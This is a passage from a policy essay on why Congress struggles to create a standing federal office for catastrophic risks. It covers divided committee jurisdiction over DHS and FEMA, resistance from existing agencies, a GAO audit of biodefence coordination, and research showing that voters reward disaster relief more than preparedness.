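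The subject stays divided after a bill becomes law, because each chamber's Appropriations Committee writes the yearly spending bills through twelve subcommittees. Separate subcommittees fund the White House, FEMA, the health department, NASA and the nuclear weapons programme, and the full committee sets each subcommittee's spending ceiling. If the new office found that a small sum would do more good in disease surveillance than in warhead maintenance, no single subcommittee could move it. The full committee would have to lower one ceiling and raise another, and the members whose subcommittee lost money would know that the office had suggested the change.

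### The overseers of homeland security

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is the best-known example of Congress creating a broad department without changing its own committees to match. DHS combined 22 existing agencies and offices, and many of the committees that had overseen them continued to claim jurisdiction.

*The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004), from the independent panel that investigated the attacks of 2001, found that leaders of the Department of Homeland Security were appearing before 88 committees and subcommittees. An expert witness from outside the administration told the commissioners that this was perhaps the largest obstacle to the department's development. The commissioners recommended that each chamber choose one permanent committee as the main point of oversight for homeland security, but predicted that reforming congressional oversight would be among the hardest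 of their recommendations to carry out.

Congress carried out part of it. In October 2004 the Senate renamed its Committee on Governmental Affairs and gave it responsibility for DHS, but senators kept large parts of the department under other committees. The Commerce Committee kept the Coast Guard and airport security, the Judiciary Committee kept immigration and the Secret Service, the Finance Committee kept customs revenue, and the Banking Committee kept flood insurance. The Senate made the change by resolution without amending Rule XXV, so the printed rule still lists the census, the Postal Service and the civil service among the committee's subjects, but not homeland security.

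The House made its temporary homeland security committee permanent in January 2005 and gave it jurisdiction over general homeland security policy and the management of the Department of Homeland Security. The Transportation and Infrastructure Committee kept the Coast Guard and natural disasters, Judiciary kept immigration policy, and Ways and Means kept customs revenue.

Two separate counts made years after the reforms were both higher than the original 88, so they give no sign that the number of overseers fell much. Pam Fessler's *Who Oversees Homeland Security? Um, Who Doesn't?* (NPR, 2010) put the number at 108. It also reported the department's own tally for 2009, when its officials answered 11,680 letters from Congress, gave 2,058 briefings and sent 232 witnesses to 166 hearings. Former members of the commission counted 92 committees and subcommittees in *Reflections on the Tenth Anniversary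 of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2014). These figures don't make a reliable trend, because people who count overseers disagree about what to include, and a subcommittee that once called a DHS witness is a much smaller burden than one that can rewrite the department's founding law.

The department's legislative record is better evidence of harm than the number of its overseers. Congress passes an authorisation law for the Pentagon every year, but by 2017, when DHS was 14 years old, it had never passed a full reauthorisation of the department. The House approved one that year by 386 votes to 41, after the chairs of eight committees had agreed in writing on how to share the work. The Senate never voted on it. The wide margin suggests that the bill's substance was not very controversial in the House, and that much of the difficulty was getting the chairs to agree.

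### Whether many overseers weaken control

More committees could mean closer supervision of an agency, since one may notice what another misses. In *Influencing the Bureaucracy* (2014), published in the *American Journal of Political Science*, Joshua Clinton, David Lewis and Jennifer Selin tested whether more committees instead weaken supervision. They used a 2007–2008 survey that asked senior federal executives how much influence the White House and Congress had over their agencies. They also used the survey to estimate the policy views of agencies, committees and the president on a common scale, since an agency might follow the president simply because its staff already shared the president's views. They then compared responses between agencies and among officials within the same agency.

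Researchers found that Congress had less influence relative to the White House when more committees were involved. Their explanation is that individual members benefit from a seat on a committee with some claim to a popular subject, which gives them reason to spread jurisdiction widely, even though this makes it harder for Congress as a whole to respond to a president.

The survey measured only officials' perceptions of influence, and only under one president. Congress also did not assign committees to agencies at random, so agencies with many committees may differ in other ways that favour the White House. The within-agency comparison reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

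The finding matters most once a catastrophic risk office exists, because an office that reports to parts of many committees may have no chair who feels personally responsible for its survival. Having one main committee per chamber does not guarantee survival either. Biological threats belong mainly to one health committee in each chamber, yet the pandemic office still lost its staff in 2025.

### Who receives the report

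The 2022 Act requires a report that covers every hazard, but committee boundaries still affect who receives it. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Homeland Security sends the report every ten years to four committees: Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs and Armed Services in the Senate, and Transportation and Infrastructure and Armed Services in the House. The House Committee on Homeland Security is not on the list, although it oversees the management of the department that must produce the report.

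The likely reason is that FEMA helps to coordinate the assessment and the Transportation and Infrastructure Committee has jurisdiction over natural disasters. The choice is defensible under House rules, but the four committees that receive the report can do little about much of its content. None of them has primary responsibility for public health, civilian AI, energy policy or the space programme. The committees that oversee most of the contributing agencies have no right under this section to receive the report, and neither do the two Appropriations committees, which would have to fund anything it recommended.

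The law asks the secretary to propose better ways to assess catastrophic risk and, where appropriate, to recommend legislation. The recipients could hold hearings on these proposals or pass the report to colleagues, but the section doesn't require them to do either.

### The FEMA bills of 2025 and 2026

FEMA comes closest on paper to a standing all-hazards body, and several members of Congress have proposed taking it out of DHS. In March 2025 Representatives Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, and Byron Donalds, a Florida Republican, introduced the FEMA Independence Act. It would make FEMA a cabinet-level agency that reports directly to the president, according to Federal News Network's *Lawmakers introduce bill to break FEMA out of DHS* (2025). On April 2 Senators Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, and Alex Padilla, the California Democrat who had helped revise the 2022 Act, introduced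 a bill with the same name and purpose. The U.S. Senate's *FEMA Independence Act of 2025* (2025) went to one committee, Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs.

A broader House bill would make FEMA independent and also rewrite the agency's main grant programmes. Sam Graves, the Missouri Republican who chairs the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, and Rick Larsen of Washington, its senior Democrat, released a draft for comment on May 8, 2025, according to the committee. They introduced the bill in July. Its text, the *Fixing Emergency Management for Americans Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), records a referral to Transportation and Infrastructure "and in addition" to Homeland Security, for a period that the Speaker would determine later.

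Graves and Larsen's committee approved the bill on September 3 by 57 votes to 3. All three opponents were Republicans, according to the Office of Rep. Huffman's *House committee approves FEMA overhaul bill* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan FEMA Bill Moves in House as Workforce Woes Grow* (2025) reports that the independent agency would have a Senate-confirmed administrator, deputy and inspector general. By the end of June 2026, the bill had 87 cosponsors from both parties and the support of associations of emergency managers, cities and counties. It still had not had a floor vote in mid-July, when Graves and Larsen renewed their campaign for it, according to Davidson's *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill* (2026).

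By taking FEMA out of DHS, the bill would weaken the House Homeland Security committee's claim to the agency and give Graves's committee a clearer one. The bill would also delete "acts of terrorism" from the explicit description of FEMA's mission, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Fixing Emergency Management for Americans Act of 2025* (2026). Terrorism is the part of emergency preparedness that Rule X gives to the Homeland Security committee, so the deletion matches the division between the committees, although the sponsors may have had other reasons for it. A FEMA with no stated role in terrorism would be a setback for anyone who wants one agency to cover every catastrophe. But the bill would also give the FEMA administrator a job that now belongs to the Secretary of Homeland Security, directing the federal Nuclear Incident Response Team during disasters.

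One obvious possible cause of the delay is the second committee, Homeland Security. It sent the bill to its emergency management subcommittee on July 24, 2025, and LegiScan's *US HB4669* (2025) lists no further action by the committee. The subcommittee held its own hearing on FEMA, *Beyond the Storm*, on November 19, 2026. The House Committee on Homeland Security's announcement listed the agency's head, Cameron Hamilton, as the only witness. Hamilton hoped to make significant changes but gave few details, News From The States reported in *FEMA chief, US House members push for emergency management changes* (2026).

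The dates don't support blaming the second committee for most of the delay. In July 2026, ten months after Graves's own committee had approved the bill, the Congressional Research Service still described it as awaiting its formal report to the House. The Congressional Budget Office was reportedly still preparing a cost estimate. The president had also appointed a council to review FEMA. Its report slipped from October 2025 to May 2026 and took a different view from the bill's on the agency's place in DHS.

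The Senate bill went to only one committee, so it did not need a second chair's support, yet it advanced less far than the House bill. In July 2026 the House bill was the only broad FEMA reform that any committee had approved in that Congress, but it had no Senate companion. *FEMA reform pushed by committee chair* (Sowers, 2026) reports that senators were instead trying to influence change from within the agency. The administration's competing plans and the lack of a Senate sponsor explain the stalled bills at least as well as divided jurisdiction does.

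Republicans lost both chambers in the midterm elections, and by late November their leaders could not reliably gather enough members for routine votes (Rosenberg, 2026, *Republican Hopes Fade for Passing Major Lame-Duck Priorities*). Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it under new committee chairs.

Delia Ramirez, an Illinois Democrat, plans a more drastic bill that would break DHS into independent agencies, according to *A plan to dismantle DHS is moving from idea to legislation* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If it passed, members would have to decide again which committee oversees each part of the department, including the parts they fought over in 2004 and 2005.

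### Why the defence bill carries other subjects

Sponsors who cannot get floor time for their own bill try to attach it to a larger one that is likely to pass. The annual defence authorisation bill is the most dependable choice. Congress has passed one every year since 1961, partly because the two Armed Services committees have clear jurisdiction over the Pentagon and few members want to defend a vote against military pay. Attaching a catastrophic risk measure to the defence bill also avoids the usual sequence of referrals and separate floor votes.

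A provision added to the annual defense bill still has to go through the committees that cover its subject. The senior Republican and Democrat on each Armed Services committee lead the negotiations over the final text. When a provision falls outside the Armed Services committees' subjects, they generally ask the leaders of the relevant committees to agree to it. Those leaders usually object in private, and the negotiators have little reason to endanger a bill worth hundreds of billions of dollars for a small provision about supervolcanoes. It is easier to drop the provision or cut the part that caused the objection.

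Members also don't vote separately on a small provision in a large bill. The 2022 defence bill ran to more than 4,000 pages, and the catastrophic risk sections filled only a few. A senator could vote for the whole bill without reading those sections, and may feel no obligation to ask two years later whether DHS has written the required plans. The negotiations also leave little public record beyond successive versions of the text. An office created through such a bill would still need a separate appropriation.

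### Offices that Congress created anyway

Jurisdiction was divided each time Congress considered a broad new body, but Congress has sometimes created one anyway. In 2002 the House leadership sent the DHS bill to twelve standing committees with a deadline of a few weeks, and had a temporary select committee, led by majority leader Dick Armey, assemble the final text. The Transportation and Infrastructure Committee wanted to keep FEMA and the Coast Guard out of the department. Armey's committee included both, and the House passed the bill about a month after its introduction. Leaders can overrule committee chairs when they care enough, as they did after the attacks of September 2001.

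Creating the pandemic office took less political pressure. Most of the bill fell under the Senate health committee, whose chair, Patty Murray, and senior Republican, Richard Burr, wrote it together. The committee approved it 20 to 2 in March 2022, and Congress added it to the year-end spending law. An office for all hazards would also involve several other committees, so no two senators could speak for the whole subject in the same way.

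The Office of the National Cyber Director is a closer comparison, because cybersecurity also spreads across many agencies and committees. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created, recommended a Senate-confirmed cyber director in the White House and a new cybersecurity committee in each chamber. The defence law enacted in January 2021 created the director's post, with up to 75 staff and a duty to review agencies' cybersecurity budgets. Congress did not create the committees, because members were unwilling to reorganise their own jurisdictions.

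The cyber director can advise an agency that its budget is inadequate but cannot change it. That limit made the office easier for other committees to accept. This suggests that divided jurisdiction still allows Congress to create new bodies, but favours those that leave the final decision to existing agencies and the committees that oversee them. The interagency committee in the 2022 bill had even less authority than the cyber director and was still removed, so jurisdiction is probably not the only reason.

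The House adopts its rules by simple majority at the start of every Congress, and Democrats will have that majority in January 2027. They could give one committee the lead on catastrophic risk in a single vote, but that would take the subject away from other incoming chairs in their own party.

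## Agency interests and the argument that specialised agencies suffice

Federal agencies that already handle single hazards would also have to work with a new coordinator, and some could lose money or authority to it. They can comment on many bills before Congress votes. Although some of their objections are self-interested, they have a sound argument that tracking asteroids and making vaccines have little in common, and that the people who know how to do each already work at NASA or with the health department.

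### How agencies resist a coordinator

A new coordinator could threaten an agency's budget, staff, legal authority and access to the president. An office that reviews budgets may recommend moving money from one department to another. An office with few employees will ask to borrow staff from agencies, usually experienced people. If the coordinator can decide who leads the response to an outbreak, the health secretary loses that power. A secretary who used to brief the president directly on a subject would share that role with an official in the White House complex.

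Agencies can act on these concerns early because congressional staff need their help. A bill that gives duties to seventeen sets of officials must use the right titles and fit the laws those officials already work under, and agency lawyers know these details best. An agency that wants to take an official position on a bill must clear it with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It can give "technical drafting assistance" more informally, usually with a notice that the comments are not an endorsement. This help is supposed to leave the policy to Congress, but small changes in wording can shift power. An office that may "direct" agencies has far more authority than one that may "coordinate with" them. Agency officials can also warn the committees that oversee them, whose chairs have their own reasons to protect their jurisdiction.

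### Theories of bureaucratic structure

The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agencies often value autonomy, meaning a settled task that nobody else interferes with, more than growth. The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012), an essay on Wilson's work, explains that in his account an agency's executives guard its turf, while front-line staff shape its culture through their daily work. These groups have different incentives, and problems can arise that neither group handles.

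Wilson gives examples of agencies that did not always seek more money. In a review of the book, the policy consultant davekasten recounts that the Agriculture Department tried to give away the food stamp programme, which made up two-thirds of its budget. The FBI did not want money for narcotics work, because it could not solve drug trafficking the way it solved kidnappings. The armed services accepted smaller budgets in return for less Pentagon supervision.

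Wilson's theory predicts that agencies will resist a coordinator who can change their work, but will also avoid taking on unfamiliar catastrophic risks. The Agriculture Department, for example, might not want to plan for a decade of failed harvests, but might still object to an office that could order it to. Under the theory, agencies could also support a new office if it would relieve them of a task they dislike.

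Terry Moe, another political scientist, gave more weight to the bargaining that creates an agency. In "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure" (1989) he wrote that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective". Student notes on the essay, Wikisum's *Moe*, summarise his reasoning. The interest groups that get a new agency created know that their opponents may hold power later, so they protect it with rigid rules. The losing groups still have enough influence to demand a compromise, and they ask for procedures that slow the agency down or let politicians interfere with it. Presidents then add their own controls. In one of Moe's cases, business groups won a fragmented structure for the federal workplace safety agency.

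Moe's theory predicts that a law on catastrophic risk would contain many duties to report and few powers to act, which describes the 2022 Act fairly well. But his account starts with interest groups, and few large ones have organised around supervolcanoes or human extinction. More likely, supporters were too weak to resist even mild objections, and existing agencies raised some of the objections that Moe expected from organised opponents.

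Amy Zegart adapted this approach to national security in *Flawed by Design* (1999), a study of the origins of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Security Council. She found that officials in rival departments had the expertise, staying power and incentive to weaken new competitors. *Spying Blind* (2007) explains why she expected more rivalry in national security than in domestic policy. The Environmental Protection Agency has no reason to care how the Social Security Administration works, but diplomats, soldiers and spies constantly depend on one another, so each agency tends to see another's gain as its own loss.

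The CIA is her clearest example. The departments of State, Justice, War and Navy worked together in the 1940s to strip the planned agency of its coordinating powers. Under the National Security Act of 1947, the CIA's director had to coordinate intelligence across the government but had strong control over budgets and personnel only within the CIA. The law also provided that existing intelligence units would "continue to collect, evaluate, correlate, and disseminate" their own intelligence.

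An all-hazards office would make domestic agencies more dependent on one another, as national security agencies already are. Zegart's theory therefore predicts the strongest resistance from the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the nuclear weapons programme, and less from NASA or the Geological Survey. The removal of the intelligence director from the 2022 bill fits this prediction, although it could also have been meant to avoid another congressional committee.

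Her cases also show that a body that starts weak can grow stronger. Later presidents used loopholes in the 1947 law to make the National Security Council staff much more powerful. The Joint Chiefs, however, were weak from the beginning because of the Navy's opposition, and they kept their ineffective structure for nearly forty years.

### Traces of agency influence in the 2022 bill

The August 2022 substitute for S. 4488, the bill behind the 2022 Act, incorporated technical drafting help from agencies. According to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, it also added a rule of construction (a clause limiting how officials and courts may interpret a law) under which nothing in the bill would supersede the FEMA administrator's authority over civilian emergency management.

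Congress kept that protection. The enacted version, *6 U.S.C. § 825* (2022), ties it to the two main laws that give FEMA its emergency powers. A second clause gives the Secretary of Homeland Security no new authority "except to coordinate and facilitate" the assessments and reports. This clause probably matters more in practice, because the secretary can ask the Energy Department for an estimate of nuclear risk but has no power under the 2022 Act to demand one.

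These traces show that agencies commented before the Senate committee voted, and that somebody wanted to leave FEMA's powers intact. They don't show which agencies commented or what else they requested. They are also poor evidence that agencies blocked the proposed interagency committee, because the same substitute kept it.

The FEMA clause also has an innocent explanation. During a disaster, officials need to know which law controls the response, and a new statute that overlaps with an old one can leave that unclear. Congress often adds clauses like this. A 2019 law on electromagnetic pulses, bursts of energy that can disable electronics and power grids, has a broader one, under which the law does not affect the existing authority of any other federal department or agency.

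Even if nobody lobbied for the clause in a particular bill, Congress's habit of preserving every existing authority means that a new coordinator begins with no power to override other agencies, and its supporters have to argue for each exception. The evidence of deliberate obstruction is much stronger for 1947, where historians have traced the four departments' campaign, than for 2022.

### The trouble with both weak and strong coordinators

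*Interagency Collaborative Arrangements and Activities* (Kaiser 2011), a study for the Congressional Research Service, distinguishes collaboration from coordination. Agencies that collaborate take part more or less voluntarily as equals, whereas coordination gives a lead official or agency formal authority over the others. Collaboration is easier to accept, but because nobody is in charge, some members may contribute little or nothing.

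Some federal coordination carries real authority. The Secret Service leads security at major events such as presidential nominating conventions, and other agencies work under its direction. But a convention lasts a few days, and everyone involved wants the same result. A catastrophic risk office would claim part of other agencies' budgets every year, for events that might not happen during the career of anyone involved.

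Suppose the director of such an office concludes that $50 million would save more lives in emergency food research than in one of the health department's programmes. If the office can only advise, the health secretary has strong reasons to decline. The department would lose the money, the Agriculture Department would get the credit, and members of Congress who support the health programme would complain.

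If the office could block the health department's budget request, the health secretary might comply. But every cabinet secretary would then have a reason to oppose creating the office, because it could block their requests too. The secretaries already have staff, lawyers and allies in Congress, while most of the people who would benefit from better planning don't know that they would, and many have not been born.

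A president can break this deadlock by backing the director in disputes, but that support can end with the next crisis or election. Congress can also limit the director to advising on budgets, as it did with the national cyber director, but that leaves the final decision with people who may not want to change.

### An audit of biodefence coordination

The best-documented recent test of such an arrangement covered only biological threats. In December 2016 Congress ordered four departments to write a joint strategy against them. The White House issued the strategy in September 2018, with a presidential memorandum that set up a steering committee of eight agencies under the health secretary. A smaller coordination team was to collect data on each agency's work and find gaps. The agencies and the White House were then to agree on joint guidance for future budgets.

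The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, interviewed officials from all eight agencies. GAO published *National Biodefense Strategy* in February 2020, as COVID-19 was spreading. The table gives the number of agencies whose officials expressed each view.

| View expressed by officials | Agencies, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| The process was somewhat or very well designed to identify the resources needed | 8 |
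| The coordination team needed staff on loan from the agencies to work best | 5 |
| They were reluctant to move resources away from their core missions | 4 |
| The steering committee could not decide how agencies should spend money or rank programmes | 4 |
| They did not know how the data would be used to find gaps and set priorities | 4 |
| Turnover among National Security Council staff had weakened White House leadership | 2 |
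| The governing bodies were well placed to assign new responsibilities | 1 |

The steering committee resembled a weak coordinator. Some agencies could not lend the coordination team anyone full-time. At one agency, no one worked full-time on the data collection, which competed with the staff's regular duties. The health department requested $5 million to administer the strategy in fiscal year 2020, but its appropriation did not include the money. The strategy's performance measures and the division of roles among agencies were due for White House approval within 120 days but still lacked it in January 2020, about a year after the deadline.

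Wilson would have predicted the officials' reluctance to move resources, but that reluctance is weak evidence of turf protection. Several officials pointed out that new duties might require money or legal authority from Congress. Federal agencies can generally spend an appropriation only for its legal purpose, so an official who refuses to redirect funds may simply be following the law. The officials also liked much of the design. GAO blamed many of the problems on missing procedures, and the health department accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, including one to write down how agencies would make and enforce joint decisions.

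The audit is also limited because it covered only the first year of a new process and the auditors could not interview the National Security Council's own experts. Even so, the biodefence effort had advantages that an all-hazards office might lack, including a cabinet secretary as chair, a presidential memorandum and a subject that Congress already understood. If eight agencies struggled to agree on priorities within biodefence, agreement across nuclear war, volcanoes and artificial intelligence would probably be harder.

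Reformers are still asking for budget powers in biodefence. A plan reposted by The Republic of Agora (2026) calls for a White House Office of Biopreparedness within the National Security Council, with "budget integration authority" over federal programmes. The office would give Congress an integrated plan for biodefence spending. Its position in the council would put it close to the president, but a later president could abolish it in a reorganisation.

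### The case for specialised agencies

Agencies can oppose a new office for selfish reasons and still be right that it is a bad idea. The first argument against an all-hazards body on the merits is that the hazards require very different tools, and putting them in one office would not make the tools for one useful against another. Astronomers find asteroids with telescopes, and engineers may be able to deflect one with a spacecraft. Reducing the risk of nuclear war depends on diplomacy, military command systems and the decisions of a few leaders. Pandemic work needs laboratories, disease surveillance and vaccines. Nobody can stop a supervolcano from erupting.

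Specialised agencies also have a record of success. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbital period by about half an hour, the first demonstration that people could change the path of a celestial body. NASA did this without a national office for catastrophic risk. A general office with a few dozen employees would depend on NASA for its estimates of asteroid risk, just as it would depend on the health department's virologists and the Energy Department's weapons scientists in their fields. If the office disagreed with any of these specialists, the specialists would usually be right.

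Even a central office with a small budget would also draw on the agencies' resources. Kaiser noted that joint arrangements take money, staff and attention from the members' other duties. Agency experts who spend a week preparing for an interagency meeting, for example, have less time for disease surveillance. In biodefence, more than 20 agencies already have a role, and the Heritage Foundation's *Clear Lines of Responsibility Would Facilitate Implementation of the National Biodefense Strategy* argued for making it clearer who does what. Another office could make responsibilities less clear. A health secretary might leave the worst pandemics to the catastrophe office, while that office assumed that the health department was handling them.

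Keeping the work in separate agencies also offers some protection. A president who dislikes one programme may leave the others alone, but could disable a combined office by leaving it without staff. The director of a combined office might also favour whichever hazard was in the news or most familiar to them, and a mistake in ranking the hazards would affect the work on all of them.

Finally, the National Security Council already exists to handle problems that cross departments, and the president it serves can give orders that the director of a new body could not. The council can take up a subject such as supervolcanoes without waiting for Congress if the president cares about it. Moving the subject to another White House office is unlikely to make an uninterested president care.

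A milder reform would keep the work in the agencies but require them to do more of it. In *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) proposed an executive order requiring each relevant agency to submit an annual plan on catastrophic and existential risks to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the part of OMB that reviews regulations. The plan would estimate the probability and size of each threat, describe the uncertainty and propose ways to reduce it. Britain uses a related arrangement, in which departments assess the risks in their own fields and the Cabinet Office combines their assessments into a national one.

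This would avoid most of the costs of a new office, but it may change little. Phillips-Robins acknowledged that an existing order requires agencies to hold annual priority-setting meetings and submit their plans, and that the order seems to have little practical effect.

### Replies to the case for specialisation

Defenders of an all-hazards body can accept that NASA should find asteroids and still ask who decides whether additional money should go to asteroids or pandemics. OMB reviews both budgets, but alongside everything else the government does. The 2022 Act's report allows some comparison of threats, but it comes once a decade and does not require anyone to change a budget.

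For years, no such comparison guided spending even within biodefence. GAO's *Biodefense* (2019) cites a 2017 audit finding that the government had no mechanism for using threat information to set budget priorities across all the agencies involved. The 2018 strategy was partly an attempt to create one. A comparison across all hazards would be more useful but less reliable, because the evidence on AI or nuclear war is much weaker than the evidence on asteroids. It might still reveal large gaps in spending or planning without precise probabilities.

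The argument about separate tools also applies better to preventing catastrophes than to surviving them. A nuclear war, a supervolcanic eruption and a large asteroid impact could each put enough soot, dust or sulphur into the upper atmosphere to reduce sunlight and harvests for years. Several kinds of catastrophe could also shut down the power grid. Better ways to grow food with little sunlight, or to restart a grid, would help after more than one kind of catastrophe.

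Existing agencies have some responsibility for these shared effects. The Agriculture Department works on food, the Energy Department works on power, and FEMA plans for relief. The 2022 Act also requires plans to provide for basic needs, defined in the U.S. Code as including food, water, shelter and basic communications. But all these agencies would need to prepare together for a long, global food shortage, and under the clause limiting the homeland security secretary's authority, nobody at DHS has the power to make them do so.

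How an organisation divides its work can also determine whether a warning reaches the top. Zegart's *Implementing Change* (2011) relays an example from the political scientists Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond. An intelligence director oversees three bureaus, each with three analysts. A bureau warns the director if at least two of its analysts are worried, and the director warns the president if at least two bureaus send warnings. The table shows which of the nine analysts see growing terrorist activity.

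| | Region A | Region B | Region C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups linked to al-Qaeda | Yes | Yes | No |
| Groups linked to Iran | Yes | No | Yes |
| Other groups | Yes | No | No |

The same information from analysts can lead to different outcomes depending on how the bureaus are divided. If each bureau covers a region, only the bureau for Region A has two worried analysts, so the president hears nothing. If each bureau covers a type of group, the al-Qaeda and Iran bureaus both send warnings and the director alerts the president.

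The government mostly organises its work on catastrophes by hazard. Several agencies might each notice a modest threat to the food supply without any of them considering it serious enough to report, while an office that followed food across all hazards could see a pattern. But that office could also miss a warning that an agency specialising in one hazard would catch. The example therefore supports adding an office that looks across hazards while keeping the specialised agencies.

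Another reply is that some hazards have no advocate. Employees, contractors and members of Congress ask for more money for existing asteroid and vaccine programmes. Almost nobody does so for a danger that has no programme, and a new danger may not clearly belong to any agency. Phillips-Robins argued that Congress, the public and the White House have the most influence over what agencies work on. A risk that none of them raises can go unattended for a long time. Some agencies also ignore risks below a probability threshold, which is reasonable for small accidents but dangerous for events that could kill billions.

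The National Security Council could take up neglected hazards, but it has often addressed biological threats late. GAO reported in 2016 that an outside study panel had found White House councils generally took up a biodefence issue only when it affected one of their prominent existing responsibilities. The staff turnover and overdue approvals in the 2020 audit are consistent with that finding. A separate office with a legal duty to look for neglected risks would have less reason to delay work on them, though the president could still ignore its findings.

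The argument that specialised agencies suffice is therefore strong against a large department that would take over the work of NASA, the health department and the Pentagon, but weaker against a small office that compares hazards, tracks shared effects and has a right to information. However, agencies could approve of such an office's purpose and still decline to reallocate any money, as happened with the biodefence steering committee.

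### Evidence that would separate turf from sound specialisation

An official protecting an agency's budget and one worried about duplication may both argue that existing agencies already do the work. Their motives are hard to observe but should lead to different behaviour.

| Evidence | If agencies are mainly protecting turf | If specialisation is the better arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Their comments on the 2022 drafts | Requests to weaken the committee's powers, with few practical examples | Specific cases of duplicated work or confused command |
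| An office limited to work that no agency does | They object anyway | They raise few objections |
| A new task that comes with new money | They remain reluctant if an outsider directs the work | They accept it if it fits their expertise |
| Problems they claim to have covered | No named staff, budget or recent exercise | Funded plans that outsiders can examine |
| Retired officials with the same expertise | More favourable than serving officials | They make the same objections |

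None of these tests is perfect. Retired officials may stay loyal to their old agency, and an agency may turn down new money because it knows the money will stop after a year. Several results that agree would be more convincing than any one alone.

The existing evidence leaves most of the table blank. The Senate committee's published account does not include the agencies' comments, and Senate committee records normally stay closed for 20 years. GAO asked biodefence officials about moving existing resources, so their answers don't show how they would respond to new resources. Congress could check much sooner whether existing agencies cover these risks, as they claim. A committee chair could ask the Agriculture Department, the Energy Department and FEMA who is planning for two years of failed harvests, how much they spend on it and when they last tested the plan.

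## Why rare disasters win few votes

Few voters will ever ask a committee chair about the risk of a rare disaster, such as a harvest failure. Preventing one costs money now, and the official who spends it will probably have left office before the disaster would have struck. Members of Congress and presidents therefore have little electoral reason to create a standing body, even where no rival committee or agency objects.

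### The odds within one term

If a hazard has the same chance *p* of striking each year, the chance that it strikes at least once in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table gives this chance for the terms of federal officials and for the 30 years over which the 2022 Act requires an estimate of cumulative risk.

| Yearly chance | House term (2 years) | Presidential term (4 years) | Senate term (6 years) | 30 years |
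|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 5.9% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 3.0% |

A homeowner who expected a one-in-four chance of fire over the life of a mortgage would buy insurance, but a disaster with the same odds has only a 2% chance of striking before a House member's next election.

Suppose the member supports a programme that halves the 1% yearly risk. In about 98 of every 100 two-year House terms, no disaster would have happened even without the programme. In about one term, a disaster happens despite the programme, and voters may conclude that the money was wasted. In the remaining term, the programme prevents a disaster, but voters see only two uneventful years. The member gets no credit in any of these cases. A member who cuts the programme is certain to save money and has only about a 1% chance of causing a disaster before the next election.

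Officials care about things other than votes, and some are free to act on them. Rob Portman, for example, was close to retirement when he sponsored the 2022 Act. But a permanent office needs money every year, and there may not always be a retiring senator to support it.

### How voters treated relief and preparedness

The best-known test of this incentive used ordinary disasters, such as floods and storms. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined county results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending. They divided the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and hurricane planning. For each election, they counted what each county had received in the previous three years.

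Counties differ in many ways that affect both votes and spending, so the researchers compared each county with itself over time. They also removed each year's national swings and controlled for disaster damage and the previous vote share of the president's party.

Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Spending on preparedness brought no detectable gain. Its estimated effect was slightly below zero, with a margin of error that allows for a small gain but not one close to the gain from relief.

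Federal spending followed the same pattern. Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within a four-year election cycle and about $15 over its useful life.

The $15 figure probably overstates what new spending would save. It is an average over past projects, and the researchers pointed out that a government that starts with the most urgent projects will get less from the next ones. Using a different method, the National Institute of Building Sciences estimated in 2019 that federal mitigation grants saved about $6 for every dollar spent. Even at $6, mitigation was a good investment that the government was neglecting.

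Healy and Malhotra also tested several explanations for the voters' behaviour. Voters did not reward preparedness projects that began and ended within a single presidential term, which made up about 45% of preparedness spending. This counts against the most familiar explanation, that voters fail to reward preparedness because the official responsible has left office. Relief spending in the final year before an election had about the same effect as relief spending over three years, which suggests that voters were not responding mainly to money spent just before an election.

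Who received the money mattered more. Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but showed no response to relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would have rewarded it in that form. An office for catastrophic risk would have the same disadvantage with voters, because it would mainly produce plans, warnings and advice for other agencies.

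The researchers had no measure of news coverage, so the low visibility of preparedness may still be part of the explanation. They noted that the government spent heavily on airport security, which passengers see every time they fly, after the attacks of 2001. They also studied Project Impact, a late-1990s FEMA programme that gave grants to 57 communities and involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democratic share of the vote was about 1.9 points more favourable in participating counties than in others. Those counties may have differed in other ways, but the result is weak evidence that officials can win some credit for preparedness by making it visible.

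### Later challenges to the finding

Later studies have mostly disputed what the voting pattern implies about voters, not the pattern itself. *Make It Rain?* (2011), by John Gasper and Andrew Reeves, covers elections for president and governor from 1970 to 2006. Voters punished presidents who refused a governor's request for disaster aid, and this effect was much larger than the punishment for bad weather. This suggests that voters paid attention to what officials did.

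*Learning about voter rationality*, a theoretical article in the *American Journal of Political Science*, shows that an event outside an official's control can change votes even when voters are rational. A flood, for example, lets voters see how the official performs under pressure. If no disaster happens, voters may ignore good preparation because they have learned nothing from it. Sean Gailmard and John Patty took the argument further in *Preventing Prevention* (2019). In their model, voters can't tell whether an official who spends on prevention has seen a real danger or wants to favour contractors. Voters are therefore reasonably suspicious, and officials spend too little on prevention.

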